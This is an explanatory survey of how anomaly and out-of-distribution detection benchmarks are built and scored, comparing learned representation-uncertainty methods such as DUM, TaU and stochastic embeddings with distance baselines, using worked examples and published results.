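# Benchmarks for anomaly and out-of-distribution detection with unsupervised representation uncertainty

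## What the benchmarks test and how they are scored

Anomaly detection is the search for items in a data set that differ markedly from most of the others, such as a fraudulent payment or an intruder's connection in a network log. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a newer, related task: deciding whether an input comes from the same source as a model's training data (in-distribution) or from a different one. Both are useful when a machine-learning model runs on inputs that nobody has checked. In one family of methods, a network learns, without labels, how uncertain its internal representation of an input is, and high uncertainty is a sign that the input is unusual. Researchers compare these methods with older ones on test data sets, and the results depend a good deal on what those data sets contain and how the methods are scored.

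A classifier can be confidently wrong about inputs from outside its training data. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis studied software that names a tumour's type from chemical marks on its DNA. They collected 33 patient samples from tumours outside the training data, so no answer on the software's list could be right. For 14 of the 33 (11 of 27 measured on one laboratory array, 3 of 6 on a newer version of it), the classifier still named a type with a confidence above 0.9, the threshold for clinical use. The team had picked samples that the deployed classifier had already got wrong, so this proportion is not an error rate. But a pathologist who read only the output could not have told those 14 from well-founded calls.

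This happens partly because a classifier's last step divides a total probability of 1 among a fixed list of classes, with no entry for "something else". Some class always gets the highest probability, and nothing prevents it from leading by a wide margin. But a layer before the output did reflect the difference. On a separate score that Alom and colleagues computed from that layer, the 27 samples had a median of 0.82, compared with 0.31 for the sarcomas in the training set.

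### Encoders, embeddings and contrastive learning

All the methods in this field operate on that inner layer. The encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called the input's embedding (or representation). The designer chooses the length of the list; Alom and colleagues used 500 numbers per tumour. If we treat the list as the coordinates of a point, similar inputs should be close together, and we can use distances to judge whether an input is unusual.

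An encoder need not come from a classifier. Contrastive learning trains one without any labels. Take a photograph and make two altered copies of it by cropping, blurring, mirroring or shifting the colours. Do the same with other photographs. Training then adjusts the encoder so that the two copies of one photograph land close together, while copies of different photographs land far apart. Wu and Goodman (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Uncertainty in Contrastive Learning*, write the objective for a photograph $x_i$, compared with $k$ others, as

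$$\mathcal{L}(x_i)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,g(t(x_i))^{\top}g(t'(x_i))/\tau}}{\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{j\in\{i,1,\dots,k\}}e^{\,g(t(x_i))^{\top}g(t_j(x_j))/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $g$ is the encoder, $t$, $t'$ and $t_j$ are random alterations, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The product of two embeddings in the exponents measures how alike they are. The top of the fraction holds the likeness of two copies of the same photograph, the bottom an average over that photograph and the $k$ others. An encoder that sent every photograph to one and the same point would make the fraction 1 and its logarithm 0. Training maximises the expression, so it rewards an encoder for making a photograph more like itself than like the rest. (Many papers put a minus sign in front and minimise, which comes to the same thing.)

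An encoder could also increase the objective by outputting larger numbers. The usual remedy is to scale every embedding to length one, which places them all on the surface of a sphere. Wu and Goodman point out that the best solution then spreads the embeddings evenly over that surface.

A standard encoder maps each input to a single point, with no measure of uncertainty. A tiny blurred crop of a street scene gets coordinates as definite as those of a sharp, centred photograph of a spatula. Methods that learn representation uncertainty try to add this measure. For instance, the Deep Uncertainty Model (DUM) of Wu and Goodman assigns a variance to each embedding from an already trained encoder.

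### Anomalies, foreign inputs and damaged ones

Papers in this area report results on several kinds of test, which readers and sometimes writers confuse with one another. Wu and Goodman's set-up is a convenient guide because it includes all of these kinds and distinguishes between them.

In anomaly detection, the detector receives the whole data set at once, including unlabeled anomalies, and must give every item a detection score, which is higher for more unusual items. There is no separate test set. Because the detector learns what is normal from data that contains anomalies, it can learn to treat them as normal if they are numerous or clustered together. Wu and Goodman ran this test on 14 tabular data sets, ranging from Ionosphere, with 351 radar readings, to Record, with 5.7 million entries.

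OOD detection uses separate data for training and scoring. The detector is trained on normal data only, then scores new inputs, some from the same source as the training data and some from elsewhere. A typical benchmark uses CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, as the normal data and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, as the out-of-distribution data. The normal test images must also be new, so that the test exposes a detector that has merely memorised its training images and flags everything else.

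In corruption detection, the anomalies are damaged versions of images of the known kind. Wu and Goodman compared clean held-out images with versions altered in 15 ways, including several sorts of noise and blur, artificial fog and JPEG compression. The alterations don't change the scene in the picture. This test would be more useful than the house-number test to a technician who wants to know whether a camera lens has fogged up.

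Researchers disagree on whether anomaly detection is part of OOD detection. Alom and colleagues list it as one branch. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two, because an anomaly may be a rare sample from the training distribution rather than a sample from a different source. The distinction affects how to respond to a flagged input. A rare but genuine heart rhythm in a hospital's own records needs a doctor's attention, whereas a recording from an unfamiliar machine may require a new model.

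Li and colleagues also sort shifts by what changes. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a new class, so the model cannot label it correctly. Their example is an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. In a covariate shift, the class is known but the input looks different, as when a model for handwritten digits is given typed ones, or a model for photographs is given cartoons. A model may still label such inputs correctly, and a good one should. All of the corruption tests use covariate shifts.

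Semantic shift ranges from near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, to far-OOD inputs, which plainly do not. This difference has a large effect on results, so an OOD detection result is hard to interpret without knowing which datasets were paired. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) applied one simple distance score to the embeddings of a small version of DINOv3, a pretrained image encoder. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it achieved 0.997 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, but 0.864 at distinguishing them from CIFAR-100, a related collection with a hundred classes. It achieved 0.714 on a harder near-OOD pairing, with 200 classes from the large photograph collection ImageNet as the normal data and a dataset named SSB-hard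 as the foreign data.

None of these tests uses the model's answers. Ranking inputs by how likely the model is to be wrong on them is a separate task called failure prediction. Shin and Kim (2026) stress in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that detecting a confidently misclassified input of a familiar kind differs in structure from detecting an unfamiliar one. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* has an example of each problem. Its classifier distinguishes three conditions and would assign a drug rash to one of them. The external validation set contained no such look-alikes, yet one of four misclassified images had a recorded probability of 1.00, an error that an unfamiliar class cannot explain.

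### Two ways to measure distance

The usual baselines for learned uncertainty are simpler scores based on distances between embeddings. Two of these scores appear in nearly every comparison.

The nearest-neighbour score stores the embeddings of all training inputs and measures how far a new one lies from its neighbours among them. In the version of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, the steps are short. Scale every embedding to length one; compute the distance from the new embedding $z^*$ to each training embedding; sort the distances; take the $k$-th smallest:

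$$r_k(z^*)=\lVert z^*-z_{(k)}\rVert_2$$

The larger $r_k$, the more unusual the input. With $k=1$, a single stray training image would make every input near it look normal, so in practice $k$ is larger. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. Alom and colleagues instead averaged the distances to the five nearest training samples. To turn the score into a decision, one picks a cut-off that, for example, 95% of normal inputs stay below, which requires no out-of-distribution examples.

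The Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, keeps only a summary of the training embeddings: their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely they spread in each direction and how the directions vary together. The label-free form that Barkley and colleagues use is

$$S(z)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

with a small constant added to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ to keep the inversion stable. The effect is to measure distance in units of the normal spread. Suppose the training embeddings have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between the two. A point 5 units from the mean along the first axis scores $25/100=0.25$, which is unremarkable. A point 5 units away along the second scores $25/1=25$.

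Where class labels exist, one can compute a separate mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$, with a covariance matrix that all classes share, and take the distance to the closest:

$$S_{\text{class}}(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

The per-class form is the older convention in image work, but it requires class labels, so a paper that compares an unsupervised method with "Mahalanobis" may be comparing it with a method that uses labels. If the training data form several clusters, the overall mean can lie in the empty space between them, and the single-mean version will then score an input in that gap as normal even though no training point is nearby. The per-class form fixes this problem, and the nearest-neighbour score also avoids it.

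Both forms of the Mahalanobis distance work best if the embeddings follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, around either one centre or one centre per class. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test for this on the embeddings of a trained classifier, and the embeddings failed it. They then compared the per-class Mahalanobis distance with their own nearest-neighbour score on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, setting each cut-off to accept 95% of normal images. Averaged over five foreign collections, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 38% of foreign images and the nearest-neighbour score accepted 29%. On the house numbers alone, the Mahalanobis distance did better, accepting 9% compared with 28%. Which distance does better therefore depends on the foreign data, which nobody has in advance in deployment.

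### Turning detection scores into a result

A detector gives each input a numerical score. The most common way to summarize a detector's performance in one number is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies flagged against the share of normal items flagged as the cut-off moves from strict to lax. The area under it is the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher detection score than a random normal item, so a detector that guesses gets 0.5. Some papers, including Wu and Goodman's, multiply AUROC by 100.

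If three anomalies have detection scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four normal items have scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are 12 pairs of one anomaly and one normal item. The anomaly at 0.9 outranks all four normal items, and the anomalies at 0.7 and 0.4 each outrank all but the one at 0.8. The anomaly therefore ranks higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Doubling every score would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

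AUROC is also a stricter measure than a significance test, which some papers report beside it. With enough images, the difference between two average scores can be statistically significant even when the scores separate individual images rather badly. For clean CIFAR-10 images and ones with artificial snow, Wu and Goodman report a p-value that rounds to zero for the difference in average score. The AUROC for the same comparison is 64.2 out of 100.

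AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, focuses on the items a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that are flagged. A common way to compute the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each anomaly. In the example, the ranking begins anomaly, normal, anomaly, anomaly, so the precisions are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and their average is 0.81. A random ranking would score about 0.43, since three of the seven items are anomalies.

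If each normal item is replaced with ten copies, the AUROC stays at 0.83 because the proportion of correctly ordered pairs has not changed. The AUPRC falls to 0.47 because ten copies of the normal item at 0.8 now rank ahead of two of the anomalies, and the AUPRC of random guessing falls to 0.07. An AUPRC therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the share of anomalies in the data and which group counts as the target. Barkley and colleagues tested the label-free Mahalanobis distance on embeddings from the language model Qwen3-4B, using CLINC150, a set of user requests sorted by intent. The AUROC was 0.903. The AUPRC was 0.976 with the familiar requests as the target and 0.683 with the unfamiliar ones, and the lower figure is the relevant one for detecting unfamiliar requests.

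A third measure, the false positive rate at 95% detection, uses a single fixed cut-off. It is the share of normal items that the detector flags when the cut-off is just low enough to catch at least 95% of the anomalies. In the small example, the detector must catch all three anomalies to reach 95%, so the cut-off must drop to 0.4. The detector then also flags one of the four normal items, the one at 0.8, so the false positive rate is 25%.

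Much of the image literature uses nearly the same name, FPR95, for the reverse measure. Sun and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, treat normal inputs as the "positive" class, set the cut-off so that 95% of them pass, and then count the foreign inputs that also pass. With the same detector and scores on the same seven items, passing all four normal ones requires a cut-off above 0.8, which also passes two of the three anomalies, or 67%. This convention counts misses rather than false alarms, so a reader who compares numbers across papers without checking which one they use may be comparing different quantities. Neither convention, nor AUROC, accounts for how rare anomalies are in practice, which largely determines how many of a monitor's alarms are false.

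### Three views of what the scores mean

Researchers who agree on these definitions disagree about how much good results on them would matter. Wu and Goodman regard learned uncertainty as a useful warning signal that can pick out noisy, anomalous and out-of-distribution inputs without labels. Barkley and colleagues find that the quality of the representation matters most, so that with a strong enough encoder, a simple distance measure performs about as well as a more elaborate detector. Li and colleagues argue that detecting inputs that are unusual to a model is the wrong goal, because an input from a different source can produce familiar features and a confident answer, while a legitimate input can produce neither.

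## The case for learned uncertainty

Detectors built on a supervised classifier do very well on standard image benchmarks, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Temperature as Uncertainty in Contrastive Learning*, but they need labeled training images. A hospital may hold a million scans and have a checked diagnosis for only a few thousand. Contrastive learning can use all million, and encoders trained this way have matched supervised ones at image classification. However, these encoders don't provide any measure of confidence in the embeddings they output.

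Distances between embeddings are a partial remedy. The nearest-neighbour score takes a lot of memory and computation, because the operator must store the embeddings of the whole training set and search them for every new input. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that a distance is always informative, because it depends on the encoder placing the input sensibly. A picture quite unlike anything in training may have no sensible place, and its embedding could land among those of ordinary pictures by accident.

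A small added network avoids the storage and the search. It trains on the same unlabeled data, needs no examples of anomalies, and produces a score in one pass. If the encoder stays frozen, every system already built on its embeddings keeps working. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) applies this approach to text by freezing BERT, a language encoder, and training only a small network that outputs a position on the sphere and a concentration $\kappa$. Freezing the rest protects the features that the text classifier depends on. A low $\kappa$ means that the embedding could plausibly lie anywhere in a wide area, which often happens with ambiguous or noisy text.

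### Why not estimate density?

Wu and Goodman decided against the alternative of modeling the density of the embedding space and flagging inputs that land in sparse regions. Their reason was that an ideal contrastive encoder spreads embeddings evenly, so density cannot separate unusual inputs from ordinary ones.

Real encoders fall short of that ideal. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (Jeong, Kim and Hero, 2025) plots the embeddings of a standard contrastive encoder, which form clear clusters. *Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) later showed that density can also be recovered from evenly spread embeddings. The paper studies joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a family of label-free encoders trained so that the embedding of a slightly altered input is predictable from that of the original. A second training term prevents the encoder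 from giving every input the same embedding, and the paper proves that this term also makes the encoder estimate the density of its training data.

The information is in how the encoder stretches space. Suppose that half of all inputs lie between 0 and 0.1 on a line and the other half between 0.1 and 1. An encoder that spreads its outputs evenly from 0 to 1 must stretch the crowded tenth over half of that range, a factor of 5, and squeeze the rest by a factor of 0.56. Those two factors are exactly the densities of the two regions. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) gives the general form, called JEPA-SCORE:

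$$JS(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\log s_i(x)$$

The $s_i(x)$ are the factors by which the encoder stretches small changes to the input $x$ in each of $r$ directions (the singular values of its Jacobian matrix). A higher score means a denser region. Wu and Goodman's objection therefore applies to the density of the embeddings, not to density in general. However, the score requires decomposing a large matrix for every image, and *Beyond Generative Priors* calls direct use impractical in procedures that repeat this step many times. Wu and Goodman's added network requires far less computation to run.

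### How the Deep Uncertainty Model works

Ordinary contrastive learning compares single inputs. The DUM compares whole distributions, each represented by a bag of $m$ examples. Two bags from the same distribution should have similar representations, and bags from different distributions should not. If $r(B)$ is the representation of bag $B$, the contrastive objective from the previous section becomes

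$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,r(B)^{\top}r(B')}}{\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{j=0}^{k}e^{\,r(B)^{\top}r(B_j)}}\right],\qquad B_0=B'$$

Here $B$ and $B'$ both come from the training data, and $B_1,\dots,B_k$ come from $k$ other distributions.

A label-free method has no such other distributions to hand, only the training data. A lower bound gets rid of them. Embeddings have limited size, so no product $r(B)^{\top}r(B_j)$ can exceed some constant $C$. The logarithm of the bottom of the fraction then cannot exceed $C$ either, and the objective is at least

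$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(B)^{\top}r(B')\right]-C$$

Maximising the first term therefore raises a lower bound on the original objective. It also means that training no longer pushes a bag away from anything else.

Next, uncertainty has to enter the representation of a bag. The frozen encoder turns example $x_i$ into an embedding $z_i$. The small network takes $z_i$ and outputs a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the two together define a Gaussian centred on $z_i$. To combine the $m$ Gaussians in a bag, Wu and Goodman multiply them. The product of Gaussians is again a Gaussian (after rescaling), and in each coordinate its mean is

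$$\mu_B=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

The bag mean $\mu_B$ is an average of the bag's embeddings that gives more weight to confident ones. It represents the bag, and training maximises the dot product of two bag means, $\mu_B^{\top}\mu_{B'}$, averaged over many pairs of bags.

Take a bag of two examples and a single coordinate. The embeddings are 1 and 0, with variances 1 and 4. The weights are $1/1=1$ and $1/4=0.25$, so the bag mean is

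$$\frac{1\times 1+0.25\times 0}{1+0.25}=0.8$$

With equal variances it would be 0.5. The network has moved the mean towards the embedding to which it assigns a lower variance. It can influence the mean only through the variances, because the embeddings are fixed.

The example also shows why $m$ must be greater than 1. In a bag of one, the weight cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction, so the mean is $z_1$ whatever the variance. The objective would then be the same for every variance, and the network would learn nothing.

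Unusual inputs should end up with high variance because of how their embeddings affect training. An embedding that points away from most of the others shifts its bag's mean and lowers the dot product with the next bag. The network can reduce this effect by giving that embedding a high variance, and so a small weight. After training, a new input goes through the encoder and then the small network, which outputs the variance used as the detection score.

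This explanation depends on the embeddings having some common direction. If the two bags are independent samples, the expected dot product equals the squared length of the average bag mean, so training favours embeddings that line up with that average. If the embeddings were spread perfectly evenly over the sphere, training would have to settle on an arbitrary direction, and the variance would measure distance from an arbitrary point. The DUM, like a density estimate, therefore needs the unevenness that an ideal contrastive encoder would remove.

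The DUM also cannot distinguish between inputs with the same embedding, because its small network receives only the embedding and so always assigns them the same variance. If an out-of-distribution image has exactly the same embedding as an ordinary one, the DUM will miss it, as a distance-based score would.

### What the objective leaves open

In the earlier bag with embeddings 1 and 0, multiplying both variances by ten, to 10 and 40, changes the weights to 0.1 and 0.025 but leaves the mean at $0.1/0.125=0.8$. The combined Gaussian has ten times the variance, but the objective uses only its mean. Training therefore fixes the variances relative to one another but does not fix their overall scale. A variance of 4 has no meaning by itself, and two training runs could rank every input identically while producing variances of quite different sizes.

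The detection score thus ranks inputs but is not a calibrated probability. A ranking is enough to compute AUROC, but someone running the detector on live inputs cannot interpret the variance as a probability of error and has to set the threshold using a sample of normal data.

Other methods can be calibrated. *Uncertainty-driven Embedding Convolution* (2025) starts from existing text encoders and adds a Laplace approximation, which estimates how uncertain a trained model's weights are. The researchers measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, on a yes-or-no task built from the search collection MS MARCO. The error fell from 0.063 to 0.036 for the encoder E5 and from 0.077 to 0.043 for GTE. But this measurement requires questions with known answers, which a label-free detector does not have.

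A second consequence applies to the tabular anomaly tasks, for which Wu and Goodman scaled the features to run from 0 to 1. They do not report it, but it follows from the formula as written. When no value is negative, raising a coordinate of a bag mean never lowers the dot product. The network can raise a coordinate by assigning low variance to large values, which gives them more weight.

Suppose a feature is 0.1 in most rows and 0.9 in a few, and a bag holds one row of each kind. With equal variances, the bag mean is 0.5, and two such bags have a product of 0.25. A variance of 1 for the rare 0.9 and 4 for the common 0.1 raises the mean to 0.74 and the product to 0.55. The reverse assignment, which would be better for anomaly detection, gives 0.26 and 0.07. The formula therefore favours low variance on 0.9, however few rows contain it. A network trained directly on such features would tend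 to treat high values as normal and low ones as unusual, regardless of how common they are. On sphere embeddings, whose coordinates can be negative, the problem does not take this form.

Wu and Goodman's appendix gives a temperature of 0.07, which the DUM formula lacks, and this discrepancy might invalidate the argument. Dividing the dot product by 0.07 would multiply the objective by about 14 and leave the best variances unchanged. But if the training code kept a denominator with other bags in it, the temperature would have a real effect and large values would no longer have a guaranteed advantage. The paper links no code that would settle this.

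Wu and Goodman's main claims are that the variance outperforms ten baselines by up to 14 percentage points across 11 anomaly detection tasks, detects new kinds of noise in images, and is competitive with supervised methods at recognising images from other data sets.

### A temperature for each input

A year later, Zhang, Wu, Goodman and colleagues proposed a simpler way to get an uncertainty score, called Temperature as Uncertainty (TaU). It reuses the temperature $\tau$, a number in the contrastive objective that researchers usually tune by hand and keep the same for all inputs. In TaU, the encoder instead outputs one extra number per input, which sets that input's temperature. A high temperature means high uncertainty.

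A small example shows why training should produce this pattern. Consider one input, its altered copy, and one unrelated input. With similarity $p$ to the copy and $n$ to the unrelated input, the loss (lower is better) is

$$\log\left(1+e^{(n-p)/\tau}\right)$$

For an easy input, with similarity $p=0.9$ to its own copy and $n=0.1$ to a different input, the loss is 0.0003 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.37 at a temperature of 1, so training lowers its temperature. For a hard input that resembles the different input slightly more than its own copy, with $p=0.5$ and $n=0.6$, the loss is 1.31 at 0.1 and 0.74 at 1, so training raises it. A higher temperature therefore indicates an input that is harder to tell apart from others. Zhang and colleagues set a minimum temperature for stability, and the network otherwise determines it.

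Unlike the DUM, TaU can base its score on the image itself, because the network that reads the image also outputs the temperature. Two inputs with the same embedding can therefore have different temperatures.

Zhang and colleagues tested TaU with two standard contrastive learning methods, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, using CIFAR-10 as the normal data. One baseline was the average distance to the ten nearest training embeddings, where ten was the best of the five neighbourhood sizes they tried. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network several times on one input, switching off random parts each time, and uses disagreement between the runs as a measure of uncertainty. An ensemble uses disagreement between separately trained networks instead. Hedged instance embeddings, which Oh, Murphy and colleagues introduced in 2018, are the closest ancestor of all the methods in this section. Their encoder maps each image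 to a Gaussian instead of a point and learns from random samples of it. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Detector | CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaU with SimCLR | 0.746 | 0.964 | 0.760 |
| TaU with MoCo-v2 | 0.728 | 0.968 | 0.746 |
| Nearest neighbours, SimCLR | 0.746 | 0.829 | 0.756 |
| Nearest neighbours, MoCo-v2 | 0.712 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Dropout, SimCLR | 0.504 | 0.684 | 0.512 |
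| Dropout, supervised network | 0.659 | 0.745 | 0.722 |
| Hedged instance embeddings | 0.509 | 0.834 | 0.508 |
| Ensemble of five SimCLR encoders | 0.532 | 0.525 | 0.513 |

Older methods of extracting uncertainty barely work on contrastive encoders. The ensemble performs close to chance on all three datasets. A likely reason is that the contrastive objective depends only on similarities between embeddings, and rotating the whole embedding sphere does not change these. Five encoders can therefore agree completely on which images are alike but give each image different coordinates. Hedged instance embeddings do well only on the house-number dataset. Zhang and colleagues point out that the method is slow because it needs many samples per image, and that nobody had shown it to work with high-dimensional embeddings.

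TaU's results against nearest neighbours are mixed. It leads by 0.135 on the house numbers with SimCLR. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD test, it ties with SimCLR and leads by 0.016 with MoCo-v2, and on TinyImageNet it leads by 0.004 with SimCLR and 0.020 with MoCo-v2. The large gain is therefore on images that plainly differ from the training data. Even that gain may be partly due to a weak encoder, since the simple distance score of Barkley and colleagues was almost perfect on the same pairing with DINOv3. Unlike nearest neighbours, though, TaU doesn't need to store or search the training set.

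Learning the temperature alongside the embeddings lowers accuracy somewhat. A simple classifier trained on SimCLR embeddings got 77.5% of CIFAR-10 images right, compared with 75.0% for the TaU version. With MoCo-v2, the figures were 72.0% and 69.0%. Zhang and colleagues think this loss is acceptable in exchange for a measure of confidence.

Zhang and colleagues also added TaU to encoders that others had trained, with ImageNet photographs as the normal data. On a SimCLR encoder, it separated house numbers with an AUROC of 0.968 and CIFAR-10 images with 0.823, but it was near chance (0.554) on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs much like ImageNet. On CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, the AUROC was far below chance, at 0.056 for CIFAR-10, 0.044 for CIFAR-100 and 0.071 for house numbers. An AUROC of 0.044 means that a random ImageNet photograph received a higher uncertainty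 score than a random CIFAR-100 image about 96% of the time. Reversing the score wouldn't fix this, because the same detector usually gave higher uncertainty to the anomalies on LSUN, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, with an AUROC of 0.779. They could not explain the behaviour, and an operator with no sample of anomalies could not have noticed it.

### Stochastic embeddings

TaU depends on an objective that compares each input with others, and Zhang and colleagues had limited success with training methods that don't make such comparisons. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues added uncertainty to two of those methods, VICReg and Barlow Twins, in *Enhancing out-of-distribution detection through stochastic embeddings in self-supervised learning*. Like contrastive learning, both methods pull together the embeddings of altered copies of an input, but they avoid mapping every input to the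 same point by making the numbers in an embedding vary independently of one another.

In the stochastic version, the network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian for each input, draws samples from it, and computes the training loss on those samples. Without a constraint, the network could shrink the variance to zero and map each input to a single point again. Janiak and colleagues therefore add a penalty for deviating from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. This penalty gives the variance an absolute scale, which the DUM lacks, though the scale depends on the penalty's weight. If the weight is too small, the variance shrinks and the embeddings become nearly deterministic.

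Their main result, for VICReg trained on CIFAR-10, is an average AUROC of 0.858 over six out-of-distribution datasets, compared with 0.796 for a supervised classifier that uses its highest class probability as the score. The 0.858 comes from a nearest-neighbour score that measures the distance between two Gaussians, using both mean and variance, instead of the distance between two points. The variance alone reached 0.784, slightly below the supervised baseline.

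Janiak and colleagues tried placing the variance either in the representation that later tasks use or in the output of a small additional network, where the training loss is applied. This choice affected the average AUROC.

| Encoder and place of the variance | Variance alone | Neighbours, points | Neighbours, Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, representation | 0.736 | 0.810 | 0.858 |
| VICReg, output | 0.784 | 0.796 | 0.785 |
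| Barlow Twins, representation | 0.745 | 0.762 | 0.813 |
| Barlow Twins, output | 0.687 | 0.808 | 0.774 |

Using the variance in the distance improves detection by about 0.05 for both encoders when the variance is in the representation, but makes detection worse for both when it is in the output. In all four rows, the variance alone does worse than the plain distance between points. But when Janiak and colleagues trained VICReg on ImageNet with the variance in the representation, a simple classifier on the embeddings was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the ordinary version.

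The Gaussian neighbour score with VICReg beats the supervised baseline on average because it is much better at recognising inputs that differ plainly from CIFAR-10. On the house numbers, it reached 0.972 and the baseline 0.790. The baseline did better on the harder tests, by 0.799 to 0.742 on CIFAR-100 and by 0.800 to 0.783 on TinyImageNet. (Janiak and colleagues list CIFAR-100 under "far" and the handwritten digits of MNIST under "near", the opposite of common usage.)

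The Gaussian distance also uses variance in an unexpected way. Janiak and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a training example, with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, to the test input, with mean $\mu_*$ and variance $\sigma_*^2$. In one coordinate the standard formula is

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_*}{\sigma_k}+\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu_*)^2}{2\sigma_*^2}-\frac12$$

Suppose the means are 2 apart and the training example has variance 1. A test input scores 2.0 if its variance is also 1, 0.8 if its variance is 4, and 8.8 if its variance is 0.25. At this separation, less certain inputs, which have higher variance, look *less* unusual. The 0.858 is good evidence that a learned distribution contains useful information, but it does not show that unusual inputs have high variance.

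An earlier version of the work, *Unveiling the Potential of Probabilistic Embeddings in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), also shows that the variance score can depend heavily on how the variances are summarized. With Barlow Twins and the variance in the output, the average variance across an embedding's coordinates gave an AUROC of 0.691 over a different set of out-of-distribution datasets. The standard deviation of the variances gave 0.831, which matched the best detector that used labels. With VICReg, the average and the standard deviation performed almost equally, at 0.788 and 0.781.

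### Recent successors and the direction of the score

Researchers still add networks to frozen encoders, now mostly to encoders that handle images and text together. *GeoFlowVLM* (2026) compares several of these networks. They differ in whether they model aleatoric uncertainty (noise or ambiguity in the input itself), epistemic uncertainty (a lack of similar training data), or both. The DUM's single variance does not separate the two. ProbVLM, one of the methods compared, predicts a spread for each embedding to model aleatoric uncertainty and uses dropout to model epistemic uncertainty. Another, REPVLM, estimates the density of embeddings on the sphere, an approach Wu and Goodman decided against.

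Jeong and colleagues used contrastive learning to train an encoder that outputs a mean and variance for each image, with a penalty much like the one Janiak and colleagues used. With learned uncertainty, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 81.5% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 39.0% to 37.7% on TinyImageNet. Surprisingly, typical members of a class had wider distributions than atypical ones.

Jeong and colleagues checked this against CIFAR-10H, a data set that records how people labelled each CIFAR-10 image. The more people disagreed about an image, the narrower its learned distribution tended to be. Cats had the narrowest distributions of the ten classes on average. They explain in a footnote that the variance measures how typical an image is, not how noisy. One paragraph of their appendix describes the relationship between disagreement and variance as both positive and negative, but the fitted lines slope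 downward in both plots.

This is the opposite of the assumption behind the DUM. If the pattern holds for anomalies, a detector that flagged high variance on this encoder would flag the most ordinary images first. TaU's scores were also backward on CLIP, so the direction of a learned uncertainty score needs to be checked on each new encoder, which requires at least a few known anomalies. That weakens the claim to work without labels, although a few dozen examples are much easier to obtain than a labelled training set.

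A method from late 2026 derives the direction from theory instead. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) uses the length of an embedding, which contrastive methods usually discard by scaling embeddings to length one. The test assumes that the embedding lengths of ordinary images follow the same distribution as the length of a vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. With $d=256$, as in the ImageNet experiment, typical lengths are close to 16, and only about 5% fall below 14.8. An image with a shorter embedding than that gets a p-value under 0.05, which can be interpreted without calibration data if the assumption about ordinary images holds. The test flags only unusually short embeddings, not long ones. This direction is chosen before seeing any anomalies, based on the prediction that altered copies of an unusual image differ more from one another, which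 shortens the embedding.

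## The case that the representation matters more than the uncertainty score

In TaU's near-OOD tests, the distance to the nearest training embeddings did about as well as the learned temperature. Some researchers think this result is typical, because almost any sensible distance will find unusual inputs if the encoder places them away from normal ones, and no score computed from the embeddings will find them otherwise. If so, a method that comes with its own encoder may beat its baselines because of the encoder, while readers credit the uncertainty score.

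### Borrowed encoders

Until 2021, the strongest label-free image detectors trained a new encoder on the normal images of each task, often for 1,000 or more passes through the data. In *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021) instead used a single encoder pretrained on ImageNet by contrastive learning, with no further training. They clustered the embeddings of the normal images and scored each new image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster.

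With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, this approach gave an AUROC of 0.983 on house numbers and 0.985 on LSUN scenes. CSI, which trained its encoder on CIFAR-10 itself, reached 0.998 and 0.975. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD test, the pretrained encoder scored 0.817, compared with 0.892 for CSI. An ImageNet encoder trained with class labels scored lower still, at 0.704. Xiao and colleagues think that a classifier mainly retains features that separate ImageNet's classes, which may be of little use on other images.

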